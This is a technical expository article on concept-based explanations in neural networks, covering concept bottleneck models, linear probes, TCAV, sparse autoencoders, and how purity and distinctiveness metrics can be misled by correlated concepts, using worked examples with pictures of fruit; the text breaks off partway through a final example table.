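# Purity and distinctiveness of learned concept detectors, and how overlapping concepts mislead explanations

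## Concept detectors and the explanations built on them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that are almost meaningless to a person reading them. Concept-based explanation methods translate these numbers into terms people already use, such as "striped", "has a beak" or "narrow joint space". An older approach, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that matter most to a decision. But *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a faithful map shows only where in the image the model focused, not what it focused on. A highlighted patch on a fire engine could matter for its colour, shape or shine, and a concept-based explanation is supposed to identify which.

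Here, a concept is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "red". A concept detector is any learned function that takes an input or a layer's activations and outputs a score for one concept. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, use the term more narrowly, for single units of an image network whose most active regions overlap sufficiently with the regions that people have marked as showing the concept. The wider sense is more useful because very different methods share the same weak point. They all attach a human word to a learned function and then use that word to make claims about the model.

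### Concept bottleneck models

The most direct way to get a detector is to build it into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) does this by splitting a network into two functions. The first, *g*, maps an input *x* to *k* concept predictions, one for each unit in a bottleneck layer, and the second, *f*, maps those predictions to the final label. The output is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so the input affects the final label only through the bottleneck. To convert an ordinary network, one resizes a layer to *k* units and adds a loss term that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept label. This requires training data with concept labels as well as final labels. One of the paper's datasets pairs knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, for grading the severity of arthritis. The other pairs bird photographs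 with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, for classifying birds into 200 species.

There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels and receives the predictions of *g* only at test time. In sequential training, *g* learns first, then *f* learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn at once, and the loss is the error on the final label plus a weight λ times the error on the concepts. Joint training therefore lets the final task reshape the concept units, more so when λ is small.

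To get an explanation from a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the user reads the predicted concepts, then changes one and checks how the final label responds. If setting "joint space narrowing" to its healthy value lowers the grade from severe to mild, the explanation is that the model graded the knee as severe because it predicted a narrow joint space. Koh and colleagues stress that such an intervention changes the concept inside the model and doesn't show cause and effect in the patient. A model can use swelling to predict arthritis, and swelling may be an excellent predictor, even if it doesn't cause the disease.

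### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

Most networks have no bottleneck, so anyone who wants a concept detector must fit one after training. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed training a small linear classifier on the activations of a single layer, separately from the network, so that training the probe doesn't change the network. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, **a** · **w** + *b*.

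Their own probes predicted the classes that the network was already learning, but the same procedure works for any label. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general case, in which the original model has its own training set and the probing classifier has a second dataset, whose examples are labelled for the property of interest. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer's activations carry information from which a simple classifier can predict the property. This doesn't show that the original model uses that information, which Belinkov counts as a main limitation of the method.

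Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tried to close that gap in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their method starts in nearly the same way. To build a detector for "striped", an analyst feeds the network photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at some layer. The concept activation vector (CAV), **v**, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. "Striped" need not have been one of the network's training labels, and a few dozen examples can be enough to fit a vector.

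What is new is the use they make of the direction. Take a picture of a zebra, with activations **a** at the chosen layer, and let *h*(**a**) be the score that the rest of the network gives to the class "zebra". Nudge the activations a very small distance along **v**. The rate at which the zebra score changes is the directional derivative

*S* = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**

and it is positive if a little more "striped" raises the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's pictures for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 90 zebra pictures out of 100, the TCAV score of "striped" for "zebra" is 0.9. Only the sign counts: a picture whose zebra score barely moves contributes as much as one whose score leaps. There is also a built-in hazard, since any collection of pictures, however arbitrary, will produce some vector. Kim and colleagues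 therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The explanation here is that the model's output for the class "zebra" is sensitive to stripes. People routinely take this to mean that the model relies on stripes, and it is much closer to that claim than a probe's accuracy is.

### Concepts discovered without labels

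Probes and CAVs can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. Other methods extract concepts from the data and leave the naming for afterwards. ACE, the method of *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), starts from a trained classifier and a set of pictures of one class. It cuts each picture into segments at several resolutions, groups segments that the network represents similarly, discards the outliers in each group, and gives every remaining group a TCAV score. The output is a ranked list of unlabelled groups of segments, perhaps one of wheels and another of road surface. Somebody has to look through each group and decide what it shows, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

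Concepts can also be discovered while the classifier is being trained. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces BotCL, which has a bottleneck like a CBM's but is trained without concept labels. BotCL learns a fixed number of concept prototypes. It finds the image regions that match each prototype and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for it, and a single linear layer turns these values into class scores. For natural photographs, BotCL replaces the missing labels with a loss that pulls together the concept values of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. Two more loss terms encourage each concept to pick out similar regions across images, and different concepts to pick out different regions.

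The explanation consists of the weights in the final layer, together with the images that activate each concept most. In one example, the explanation for a great white shark is part of the mouth plus the fins, but the words "mouth" and "fins" come from a person looking at the images. Sinha and Zhang (2025) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that this kind of learning leaves interpretation to whoever uses the model.

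### Sparse autoencoder features

In language models the favoured tool for discovery is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One might hope to read concepts straight off individual neurons, but many neurons respond to a jumble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was to train a second network on the first one's activations, with the first one frozen. It rewrites each activation vector as a constant plus a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

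**a** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

An encoder computes the non-negative weights *f* from the activations, and a decoder uses the directions **d** to reconstruct the activation vector. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty discourages using many directions at once, so most of the weights are exactly zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 directions.

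Each dictionary entry is a feature. Its weight *f* is the detector's output, and its direction **d** is what the feature contributes to the activations. To explain a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most, proposes a name, and may then raise or lower its weight to see how the model's output changes. The loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so the name is a guess that needs testing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates three meanings of "sentiment feature", each of which needs its own evidence: that the feature predicts sentiment, that adjusting it steers the sentiment of the output, or that the model itself uses it to determine sentiment.

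*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that CBMs and SAEs both learn a set of directions in activation space and describe an input by how much of each direction it contains. A CBM learns its directions from human labels, while an SAE learns them by optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity. A CAV is also a direction, by construction. How a method finds its directions therefore does not by itself protect it from the problems caused by overlapping concept directions.

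### Soft outputs, hard outputs and AUC

Nearly all these detectors produce a soft output, which is a probability or an unbounded score. A hard output is 0 or 1, usually obtained by applying a threshold. The method in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) combines a text's similarities to concept directions at several layers into one score, then applies a threshold to get a yes or no. In a CBM, the choice between soft and hard outputs affects what the second half of the network receives. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues pass on real-valued scores, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls soft concept encoding. Wang and colleagues use continuous concept values, with a loss term that pushes them towards 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.5 turns scores of 0.71 and 0.93 both into 1, which loses the difference between them. A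 soft output keeps that difference, but it can also carry information unrelated to the concept.

Researchers often judge a soft detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not require picking a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen example with the concept higher than a randomly chosen example without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so researchers can compare detectors whose outputs are on different scales. *PoolBench* (2026) does this for linear and non-linear probes on the same concepts.

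### A thousand pictures of fruit

Imagine 1,000 pictures of fruit, each with a true label for "red" and another for "round". The two properties tend to occur together:

| | Round | Not round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not red | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The correlation between two yes-or-no labels measures how much more or less often both are present than chance would predict, rescaled so that 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no linear association and −1 means perfect opposition. Half the pictures are red and half are round, so if the labels were independent, 0.25 of the pictures would be both. The actual fraction is 0.4, an excess of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The correlation is this excess divided by the product of the two labels' standard deviations. A label that is present half the time has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the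 correlation is 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

We can measure how well one label predicts the other by treating "round" as a detector for "red" that scores 1 for round fruit and 0 for the rest. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn red picture scores higher than a randomly drawn picture that is not red, with ties counting as half. The red picture is round with probability 0.8, and the other is round with probability 0.2. The red picture scores higher when it is round and the other is not, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie when both are round (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) or neither is (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), which has a total probability of 0.32. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.8. The table is symmetric, so "red" predicts "round" equally well.

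Suppose someone trains a classifier on these pictures to pick out apples, fits a detector called "red", and reports that the classifier relies on red. What must be true of the detector for the report to be true?

A concept detector must be accurate, but accuracy on these pictures is limited evidence that it has learned the intended concept. A function that responded only to roundness, with no access to colour, would still get the "red" label right for 800 of the 1,000. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still show high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. Calling a vector "red" assumes, as Nicolson and colleagues put it, that the word is a complete and accurate description of what the vector encodes, and the fitting procedure doesn't guarantee that.

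The detector should carry no more information about roundness than the true "red" label does. Requiring it to carry none would be too strict, because the label predicts "round" with an AUC of 0.8. Impurity scores are meant to measure how much information the detector carries beyond what is in the label.

Even if a detector responds only to red, the classifier might not rely on red, or on colour at all. To check, one would change the model's internal representation of red, leave its representation of roundness as it was, and see whether its classification of apples changes. Koh and colleagues doubt that a good detector is enough to do this in a network without a bottleneck. Even when some combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it remains unclear how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes.

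## Purity: whether a detector carries only its own concept

A "red" detector applied to fruit can misidentify the color, or it can identify the color perfectly while its output also contains information about the fruit's shape. Researchers have used "purity" for tests of accuracy, tests of this extra information, and scores that combine the two. Readers can therefore learn little from a purity score unless they know how it was calculated.

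In work on graph networks, "purity" has an unrelated meaning. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) groups the nodes that a graph network represents similarly and treats each group as a concept. It then compares the neighbourhoods around these nodes by counting the edits, such as adding or deleting a link, needed to turn one into another. A concept is pure if the count is 0. This measures how alike the examples in one group are, not how much a detector reveals about other concepts.

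### AUC for the detector's own concept

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, trained image networks so that chosen axes of a layer line up with chosen concepts. They tested the axes on photographs cropped to a single labelled object, covering 80 kinds of object. An "airplane" axis should rank the airplane crops above the crops of the other 79 kinds, and they called the AUC of that ranking the purity of the axis. Across the 14 concepts tested, their axes generally scored higher than CAVs or the best single filter of an ordinary network.

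This test measures accuracy, and an accurate detector may still rely on a proxy instead of the concept it is named after. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to an early layer, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. Blue sky rarely appears behind beds, so a sky detector could rank these crops fairly well.

A detector can also rank its own concept perfectly and pack other information into the exact values of its scores. Suppose a "red" detector gives these outputs for the thousand pictures of fruit:

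| Pictures | Number | Score for "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 400 | 0.95 |
| Red, not round | 100 | 0.85 |
| Neither red nor round | 400 | 0.15 |
| Round, not red | 100 | 0.05 |

Every red picture scores higher than every picture that is not red, so the AUC for "red" is 1. But the score also reveals the shape of every fruit, because the highest and lowest values mean "round" and the two middle values mean "not round".

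Ranking the pictures by roundness with the same score would not reveal the problem. A round fruit scores above all the non-round fruits if it is red, which has probability 0.8, and below all of them otherwise. The AUC for "round" is therefore 0.8, the same as for the true "red" label. Finding the hidden information requires a second model that can learn that both extremes of the score mean "round".

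### Independent concepts and the standard of chance

When concepts are independent, a pure detector should predict its own concept with an AUC near 1 and every other concept with an AUC near 0.5. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, applied this test to data they generated from three independent random numbers. Each concept was whether one of the numbers was positive, and the final task was to predict whether at least two were.

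In the concept bottleneck model they trained, each unit predicted its own concept best, but it also predicted the other two with AUCs above 0.6. The labels in these data have no correlation for a detector to copy, so the excess must come from the way the model learned. (Researchers call this leakage, and it can occur whether or not concepts are correlated.)

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested detectors trained with concept whitening on handwritten digits, using the concepts "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". The detectors met all of Chen and colleagues' criteria for purity, but a classifier could still predict any of the three concepts from any of the axes. This is partly because the AUC test reduces each axis to one number per image, while the rest of the network receives a whole map of activations. Decorrelation is also weaker than independence, because a score can be uncorrelated with roundness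 even when both very high and very low values indicate a round object.

However, even a perfect digit detector would fail a strict test that requires it to predict other digits no better than chance. An image of a 1 is not an image of a 2, so the true label "is 1" carries some information about "is 2". If all ten digits are equally common, that label predicts "is 2" with a calculated AUC of about 0.56, compared with 0.5 for chance. The excess is small for the digits but large for the fruit, where "red" predicts "round" with an AUC of 0.8.

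Researchers still judge purity against chance. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) study subspaces, which are sets of directions in a layer's activation space, rather than single scores. They define the purity of one concept's subspace as the error rate of a classifier predicting another concept from it. A higher error rate means a purer subspace, and the best possible rate is that of always guessing the most common class. They warn in a footnote that no subspace can reach this rate if the concepts themselves are entangled.

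### The purity matrix and the oracle impurity score

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) replaced chance with a baseline that depends on the data. They call a detector pure if it predicts other concepts about as well as the true label for its own concept would. If the labels are independent, this reduces to the test that Mahinpei and colleagues used.

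The calculation needs *k* detectors, one per concept, and a set of labelled test examples. For each detector *i* and concept *j*, a small helper network learns from 80% of the examples to predict label *j* from the output of detector *i* alone. The helper's AUC on the remaining 20% becomes the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the purity matrix **P**. Diagonal entries show how well each detector predicts its own concept, and the other entries show how well it predicts the other concepts. The helpers are non-linear, with one hidden layer of 32 units, so they can learn rules such as "both extremes mean round".

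One then repeats the procedure with the true labels in place of the detectors' outputs. This gives the oracle matrix **L**, which has 1s on its diagonal and shows elsewhere how well the labels predict one another. The oracle impurity score measures the distance between the two matrices:

OIS = (2/*k*) × √( Σ (*P*ᵢⱼ − *L*ᵢⱼ)² )

The sum runs over all *k*² entries. A helper can reverse a backwards ranking, so its AUC should not fall much below 0.5. Two matching entries can therefore differ by at most about 0.5. The square root is then at most *k*/2, and multiplying by 2/*k* puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means each detector predicts every concept exactly as well as its own label does.

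Suppose that the fruit detectors each score 0.95 on their own concept and 0.90 on the other:

| | AUC for "red" | AUC for "round" |
|---|---|---|
| True "red" label | 1 | 0.80 |
| True "round" label | 0.80 | 1 |
| "Red" detector | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| "Round" detector | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Each detector falls short of the label by 0.05 on its own concept and exceeds it by 0.10 on the other. With two concepts the factor 2/*k* is 1, so the score is √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05²) = √0.025, or about 0.16. The detectors' accuracy of 0.95 on their own concepts does not reveal the excess information they carry about the other concept. Comparing their 0.90 on the other concept with chance would overstate that excess, because the labels alone already reach 0.80.

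The formula squares the differences, so it penalises a detector for carrying less information than the labels as well as for carrying more. For example, two detectors might output the true labels, except that a random 10% of their outputs are wrong, with errors unrelated to the other concept. Each detector would have an AUC of 0.90 for its own concept and 0.74 for the other, against 1 and 0.80 for the labels. The pair would score √(2 × (0.10² + 0.06²)), or 0.165, which is slightly worse than the pair that does carry excess information. Two detectors that output pure noise would score 0.82, though they carry no information.

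Anyone using the score should therefore also look at the matrices. Where **P** exceeds **L** off the diagonal, the detector carries too much information about another concept. Where **P** is smaller than **L**, either the detector is inaccurate or the helper has failed to extract information that the detector carries. These are the only possible explanations, because a detector that reproduces its label exactly carries everything the label does.

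In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) used images of three playing cards, where each concept is the presence of a particular card. They trained some models on random deals and others on poker hands, in which certain cards tend to appear together, then measured the impurity of both on the poker hands. The models trained on random deals had a slightly higher impurity score, 0.21 against 0.19. Furby and colleagues suggest that these models lacked associations between cards that the poker labels contain, and the models' matrices do show weaker associations. If so, they scored worse because they carried too little information about other cards. But the standard deviations were 0.03 and 0.02, so the difference in scores is weak evidence by itself.

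Accuracy probably also affects the results of Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. They compared bottlenecks trained on expert labels with bottlenecks trained on labels or similarity scores from vision-language models. Across three datasets, the impurity scores were 0.08 to 0.13 with expert labels and 0.10 to 0.20 without them. The scores tended to be higher where the detectors were less accurate, as one would expect of a score that penalises inaccuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, because Debole and colleagues describe a calculation from measures of predictive importance rather than AUCs, and their printed formula has no square root.

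### The niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over several detectors so that no single one reveals it. Suppose the "red" and "shiny" detectors each shift their scores slightly up or down, in the same direction when the fruit is round and in opposite directions when it isn't. Neither score alone carries extra information about roundness, but the two together reveal it. The oracle score is computed from one detector at a time, so it would miss this.

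Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the niche impurity score for such cases. For each concept *j*, they calculate the absolute correlation between its label and the output of every detector. The detectors whose correlation is above a threshold β form the concept's niche. They then use a classifier to predict concept *j* from the remaining detectors, which should carry no information about it. The classifier's AUC is the niche impurity. The final score averages this AUC over all concepts, then over thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A score near 0.5 means that detectors outside the niche are useless for predicting the concept, while a score of 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

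Unlike the oracle score, the niche score does not subtract the result obtained from the labels themselves. For example, suppose two fruit detectors, "red" and "round", exactly match their labels. At thresholds below 0.6, both detectors belong to the niche of "red", so nothing remains outside it and the AUC is 0.5. At higher thresholds, the "round" detector falls outside the niche and predicts "red" with an AUC of 0.8. Averaged over all thresholds, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, though neither detector has any impurity.

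Soft outputs can also raise the impurity score. If a detector's output has a correlation of only 0.7 with its own label, the detector falls outside its own niche at thresholds above 0.7, and the classifier can then use it to predict the concept it is supposed to detect. Both results are calculated from the definition, and they suggest using the niche score only to compare models on the same data.

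### A test with deliberately impure codes

Disentanglement learning, a neighbouring field, trains networks to recover the separate factors that generated the data, such as an object's size and position. It already had many metrics for whether each unit of a network captures one factor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues objected that these metrics often assume a single number represents each concept and treat any dependence between concepts as a fault, although real labels are often correlated. They also suspected that the metrics would miss information hidden in the fine detail of soft outputs.

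To check, they constructed detector outputs by hand for 3,000 generated examples with five mildly correlated yes-or-no concepts, encoding each example in two ways. The pure code for a concept was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. For the impure code, they divided each of these ranges into 16 narrow slots, one for every combination of the other four concepts, and drew the number from the matching slot, so one number is enough to determine all five concepts.

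| Metric | Pure codes | Impure codes |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| SAP (higher is better) | 48.74% | 48.83% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| R⁴ (higher is better) | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The last four rows are disentanglement metrics. SAP, R⁴ and the mutual information gap compare how strongly a factor is tied to its best-matching unit and to other units, each in a different way. DCI disentanglement measures whether each unit is useful for predicting only one factor. Only DCI shows a significant difference between the codes, and that difference is less than half a percentage point.

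This is good evidence that the standard metrics, as people run them, can overlook severe impurity, but weaker evidence against the ideas behind them. To compute the mutual information gap, the experimenters sorted the outputs into 20 bins. Over a range from 0 to 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, the same width as the range that holds all 16 slots. This binning erases nearly everything that distinguishes the two codes.

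The helper networks also handled this fine detail poorly. Ideal helpers would predict every concept from any impure code with an AUC of 1, while the true labels would predict one another at only about 0.58, if the hidden variables behind them have unit variance and the stated covariance of 0.25. The formula then gives an oracle score of about 0.75, far above the measured 0.23, so the helpers missed most of the planted information. A low oracle score shows that small networks of this kind extracted little excess information, and a larger or better-trained network might extract more. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that the scores settle once the helpers have about 32 hidden units, but they checked this on models trained on simple images, not on codes built to hide information.

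The pure codes carry exactly the information in the labels, so they should score 0. They scored 4.69%, which indicates the noise in the method. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found that this noise is a serious problem in practice. They computed the oracle score for concept bottleneck models with hard outputs. It was above zero on every dataset and comparable to the scores of soft models with substantial leakage. Repeated evaluations of the same model also varied so much that the score usually couldn't separate a leakier model from a cleaner one. The niche score was also very high for hard models.

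Parisini and colleagues, who propose their own leakage scores based on mutual information, argue that any sound measure must be zero for hard models. This rule is too strong for purity, because a hard "round" detector can output a copy of the "red" label. Their finding about the noise doesn't depend on the rule. Both criticized scores are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026).

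### Which models learn purer detectors

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used both scores to compare several families of models on three synthetic tasks, one with tables of numbers and two with images of simple shapes. More supervision did not always produce purer detectors. Concept bottleneck models, which are trained with concept labels, had the lowest impurity on both scores. Concept whitening also uses concept labels, but its oracle scores were as bad as or worse than those of methods that use none.

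Two of the methods without concept labels, CCD and SENN, discover concepts while learning the final task. CCD's concepts were purer than SENN's, perhaps because CCD's training loss rewards concepts that differ from one another. But both methods had higher oracle impurity than some variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images without task labels.

The two scores ranked the autoencoders differently. Those that learned from images alone were purer by the oracle score, while those that also learned from pairs of images sharing at least one factor were purer by the niche score. A follow-up analysis suggested that the autoencoders trained on pairs did better on the niche score because their codes predicted the concepts less well overall, which left less information to find outside any niche.

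Inaccuracy also complicates the oracle ranking. A method without concept labels doesn't specify which unit represents which concept, so units have to be matched to concepts before the purity matrix is filled in. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did this greedily, pairing the unit and concept with the highest AUC, then the best remaining pair, and so on. If no unit in a model corresponds well to "round", the diagonal entry for "round" will be low, and the oracle score will rise even if no unit carries excess information. The researchers report that the concepts of CCD and SENN correspond poorly to the labelled ones. The ranking is a fair guide to which models represent the labelled concepts cleanly and accurately, but not to which models carry the most information about other concepts.

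### When one detector copies another

Suppose the "red" detector is perfect, but the "round" detector ignores shape and also outputs the "red" label. No explanation that mentions "round" could be trusted, so a score that rises with impurity should be high. In the fruit data, the false "round" detector predicts "round" with an AUC of 0.8, compared with 1 for the true "round" label, and "red" with an AUC of 1, compared with 0.8 for the true "round" label. The "red" detector contributes no error, so the oracle score is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28.

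Now make the two properties occur together more often, keeping half the fruit red and half round. If the labels have correlation *r*, each predicts the other with an AUC of (1 + *r*)/2, and the oracle score works out at (1 − *r*)/√2. These figures are calculations from the formula, assuming ideal helpers, and not measurements:

| Correlation between "red" and "round" | AUC of one label for the other | Oracle score of the copying pair |
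|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Every row uses the same detector, which responds to colour and would classify a green melon as "not round". Only the pictures change, yet the score falls from 0.71 to zero. At a correlation of 0.96, the score is already below the 4.69% that the pure codes received from noise alone.

Such a detector barely changes the score when there are many concepts, even if the labels are independent. If one detector out of 112 copies another and the rest are perfect, the formula gives about 0.013, because the factor 2/*k* shrinks the effect of a single fault as the number of concepts grows.

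Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues state that their metrics are robust to concept correlations. Their evidence is that the model families ranked in the same order on uncorrelated and highly correlated data. This supports using the score to compare kinds of model at the correlations they tested, but those were moderate, at least in one of the image tasks. The most correlated version of that task restricts each factor to half its values, depending on the factor before it, which works out to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between neighbouring concepts. At that level, a copying pair would still score about 0.5. The stable ranking is therefore no evidence that the score can find a copied concept when two labels almost always agree.

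The zero in the last row follows from the definition of purity. Purity measures whether a detector carries more than its true label does. When "red" and "round" always agree, the "red" label carries everything that the "round" label does, so nothing in the data could reveal the copy. Furby and colleagues likewise note that the score for their cards will be low if the labels are highly correlated and the detectors share that correlation.

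*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) examines whether detectors use the part of the input where their concept is located. Both impurity scores indicated no impurity in models that failed this test. The scores compare a detector's outputs with labels, so they miss detectors that produce the right outputs from the wrong part of an image. The researchers had to perturb the inputs and check whether the predictions changed to find the problem.

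One should therefore measure purity on data in which the concepts vary separately, even if the detector was trained on data in which they don't. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this for a different measure, selecting features on one dataset and then scoring them on a test set whose concepts have no built-in correlation. On such data the true labels predict one another only at chance, so the comparison with the labels gives the same answer as the simpler test for independent concepts. The comparison is still necessary for pairs of concepts that can never vary separately, such as "red" and "coloured", since every red fruit is coloured.

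For "red" and "round", the thousand pictures are enough to build a balanced set. Taking 100 from each of the four groups gives 400 pictures in which colour and shape are uncorrelated, and on these the false "round" detector's AUC for "round" drops to 0.5. At a correlation of 0.96, the two rare groups would have only 10 pictures each, enough for a balanced set of 40. At a correlation of 1, they would be empty, and someone would have to photograph objects such as red bananas and green melons to fill them.

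## Distinctiveness: whether two detectors pick out different things

A set of pure detectors can still be misleading, because two of them may pick out the same concept. Concept labels can reveal the duplicate, but a method that discovers its own concepts has no labels to check against. It may learn two detectors for "red", and a person who looks at the pictures that most activate each one will correctly call both "red".

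Duplicate detectors make an explanation longer and can make it wrong. Suppose an apple classifier adds 4 to its score when a fruit is red. With two identical "red" detectors, its final layer can split that weight into 2 and 2, or into 7 and −3, without changing any output. Anyone reading the weights 7 and −3 would conclude that one kind of redness counts for apples and another counts against them.

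Researchers usually require the concepts they discover to differ from one another, though they use various names for this requirement. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced SENN, calls it diversity, meaning that a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to represent an input. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* makes it part of "coherency", which requires a concept's examples to resemble each other and to differ from the examples of other concepts. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) trains a text model whose concepts are short runs of words, with one penalty that discourages concepts from selecting the same words and another that discourages them from having similar internal representations. The second penalty can catch duplicates that the first misses, such as one concept that selects "cheap" and another that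 selects "inexpensive".

Wang and colleagues trained BotCL, the bottleneck model that learns its concepts without concept labels, to keep those concepts distinct. They then measured purity and distinctiveness separately.

### How BotCL pushes concepts apart

For each concept, BotCL produces an attention map, which gives every position in the image a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept appears there. It uses this map to take a weighted sum of the network's image features. The result, **v**, describes what the network found in the region that the concept picked out. During training, BotCL combines **v** over the images in a batch that activate the concept more than average, which gives one vector **v̄** per concept. The distinctiveness loss for *k* concepts is

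*L* = Σ sim(**v̄**ᵢ, **v̄**ⱼ) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

where the sum runs over pairs of concepts and "sim" is the cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, so reducing the loss pushes the concepts' average features apart. A companion loss pulls together the features of a single concept across different images.

For handwritten digits, BotCL also makes the concepts compete for each position in the image. *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* explains that this would not suit natural photographs, where a colour and a texture can occupy the same position.

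The distinctiveness loss depends on the network's features for the regions, not on which images the regions come from. A "wing" concept and a "leg" concept can have a low loss because their features are very different, even if both are present in every bird picture. If two concepts are always present together, BotCL's final layer gets the same information twice.

Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the loss has worked. When Wang and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses, accuracy hardly changed on bird photographs or on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers suggest that quite different sets of concepts can support similar accuracy. Very large weights, however, made training fail.

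### Coverage on a set of synthetic shapes

Measuring distinctiveness directly requires data in which the right concepts are known. Wang and colleagues regenerated a synthetic dataset from *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with 18,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Each image is a 7 × 7 grid with coloured shapes in some cells. Five of the 15 kinds of shape determine the image's labels, and the other ten kinds and the colours are noise. The 15 labels are logical combinations of those five shapes, such as "contains shape 3" and "contains shape 2 or shape 3, but not both". An image can have several labels.

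A concept's region is the part of the image where its attention is above 0.2. The concept covers a shape if its region includes more than 90% of the shape's cell. The coverage *C*(*s*, *i*) of shape *s* by concept *i* is the share of images containing *s* in which concept *i* covers it. (This is the definition in the supplement. The main paper averages over the images in which the concept is active, which would give lower values for a concept that responds to several shapes.)

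Wang and colleagues then match each target shape to a concept so that the total coverage is as high as possible, and compute three scores from the matched concepts:

- Completeness is the average of *C*(*s*, *i*) over the matched pairs.
- Purity is the average of *C*(*s*, *i*) / Σ *C*(*s*′, *i*) over the matched pairs, where the sum runs over all five target shapes.
- Distinctiveness is the average of (1/5) × Σ |*C*(*s*, *i*) − *C*(*s*, *j*)| over pairs of matched concepts *i* and *j*, where the sum again runs over the five shapes.

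Purity here is the share of a concept's coverage that falls on its own shape. Unlike the oracle impurity score, it does not adjust for correlated labels. It also ignores noise shapes, because covering a noise shape along with a target shape does not make a concept worse for predicting the labels.

Two small examples show how purity and distinctiveness can come apart. Concepts A and B are pure but duplicated:

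| | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shape 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
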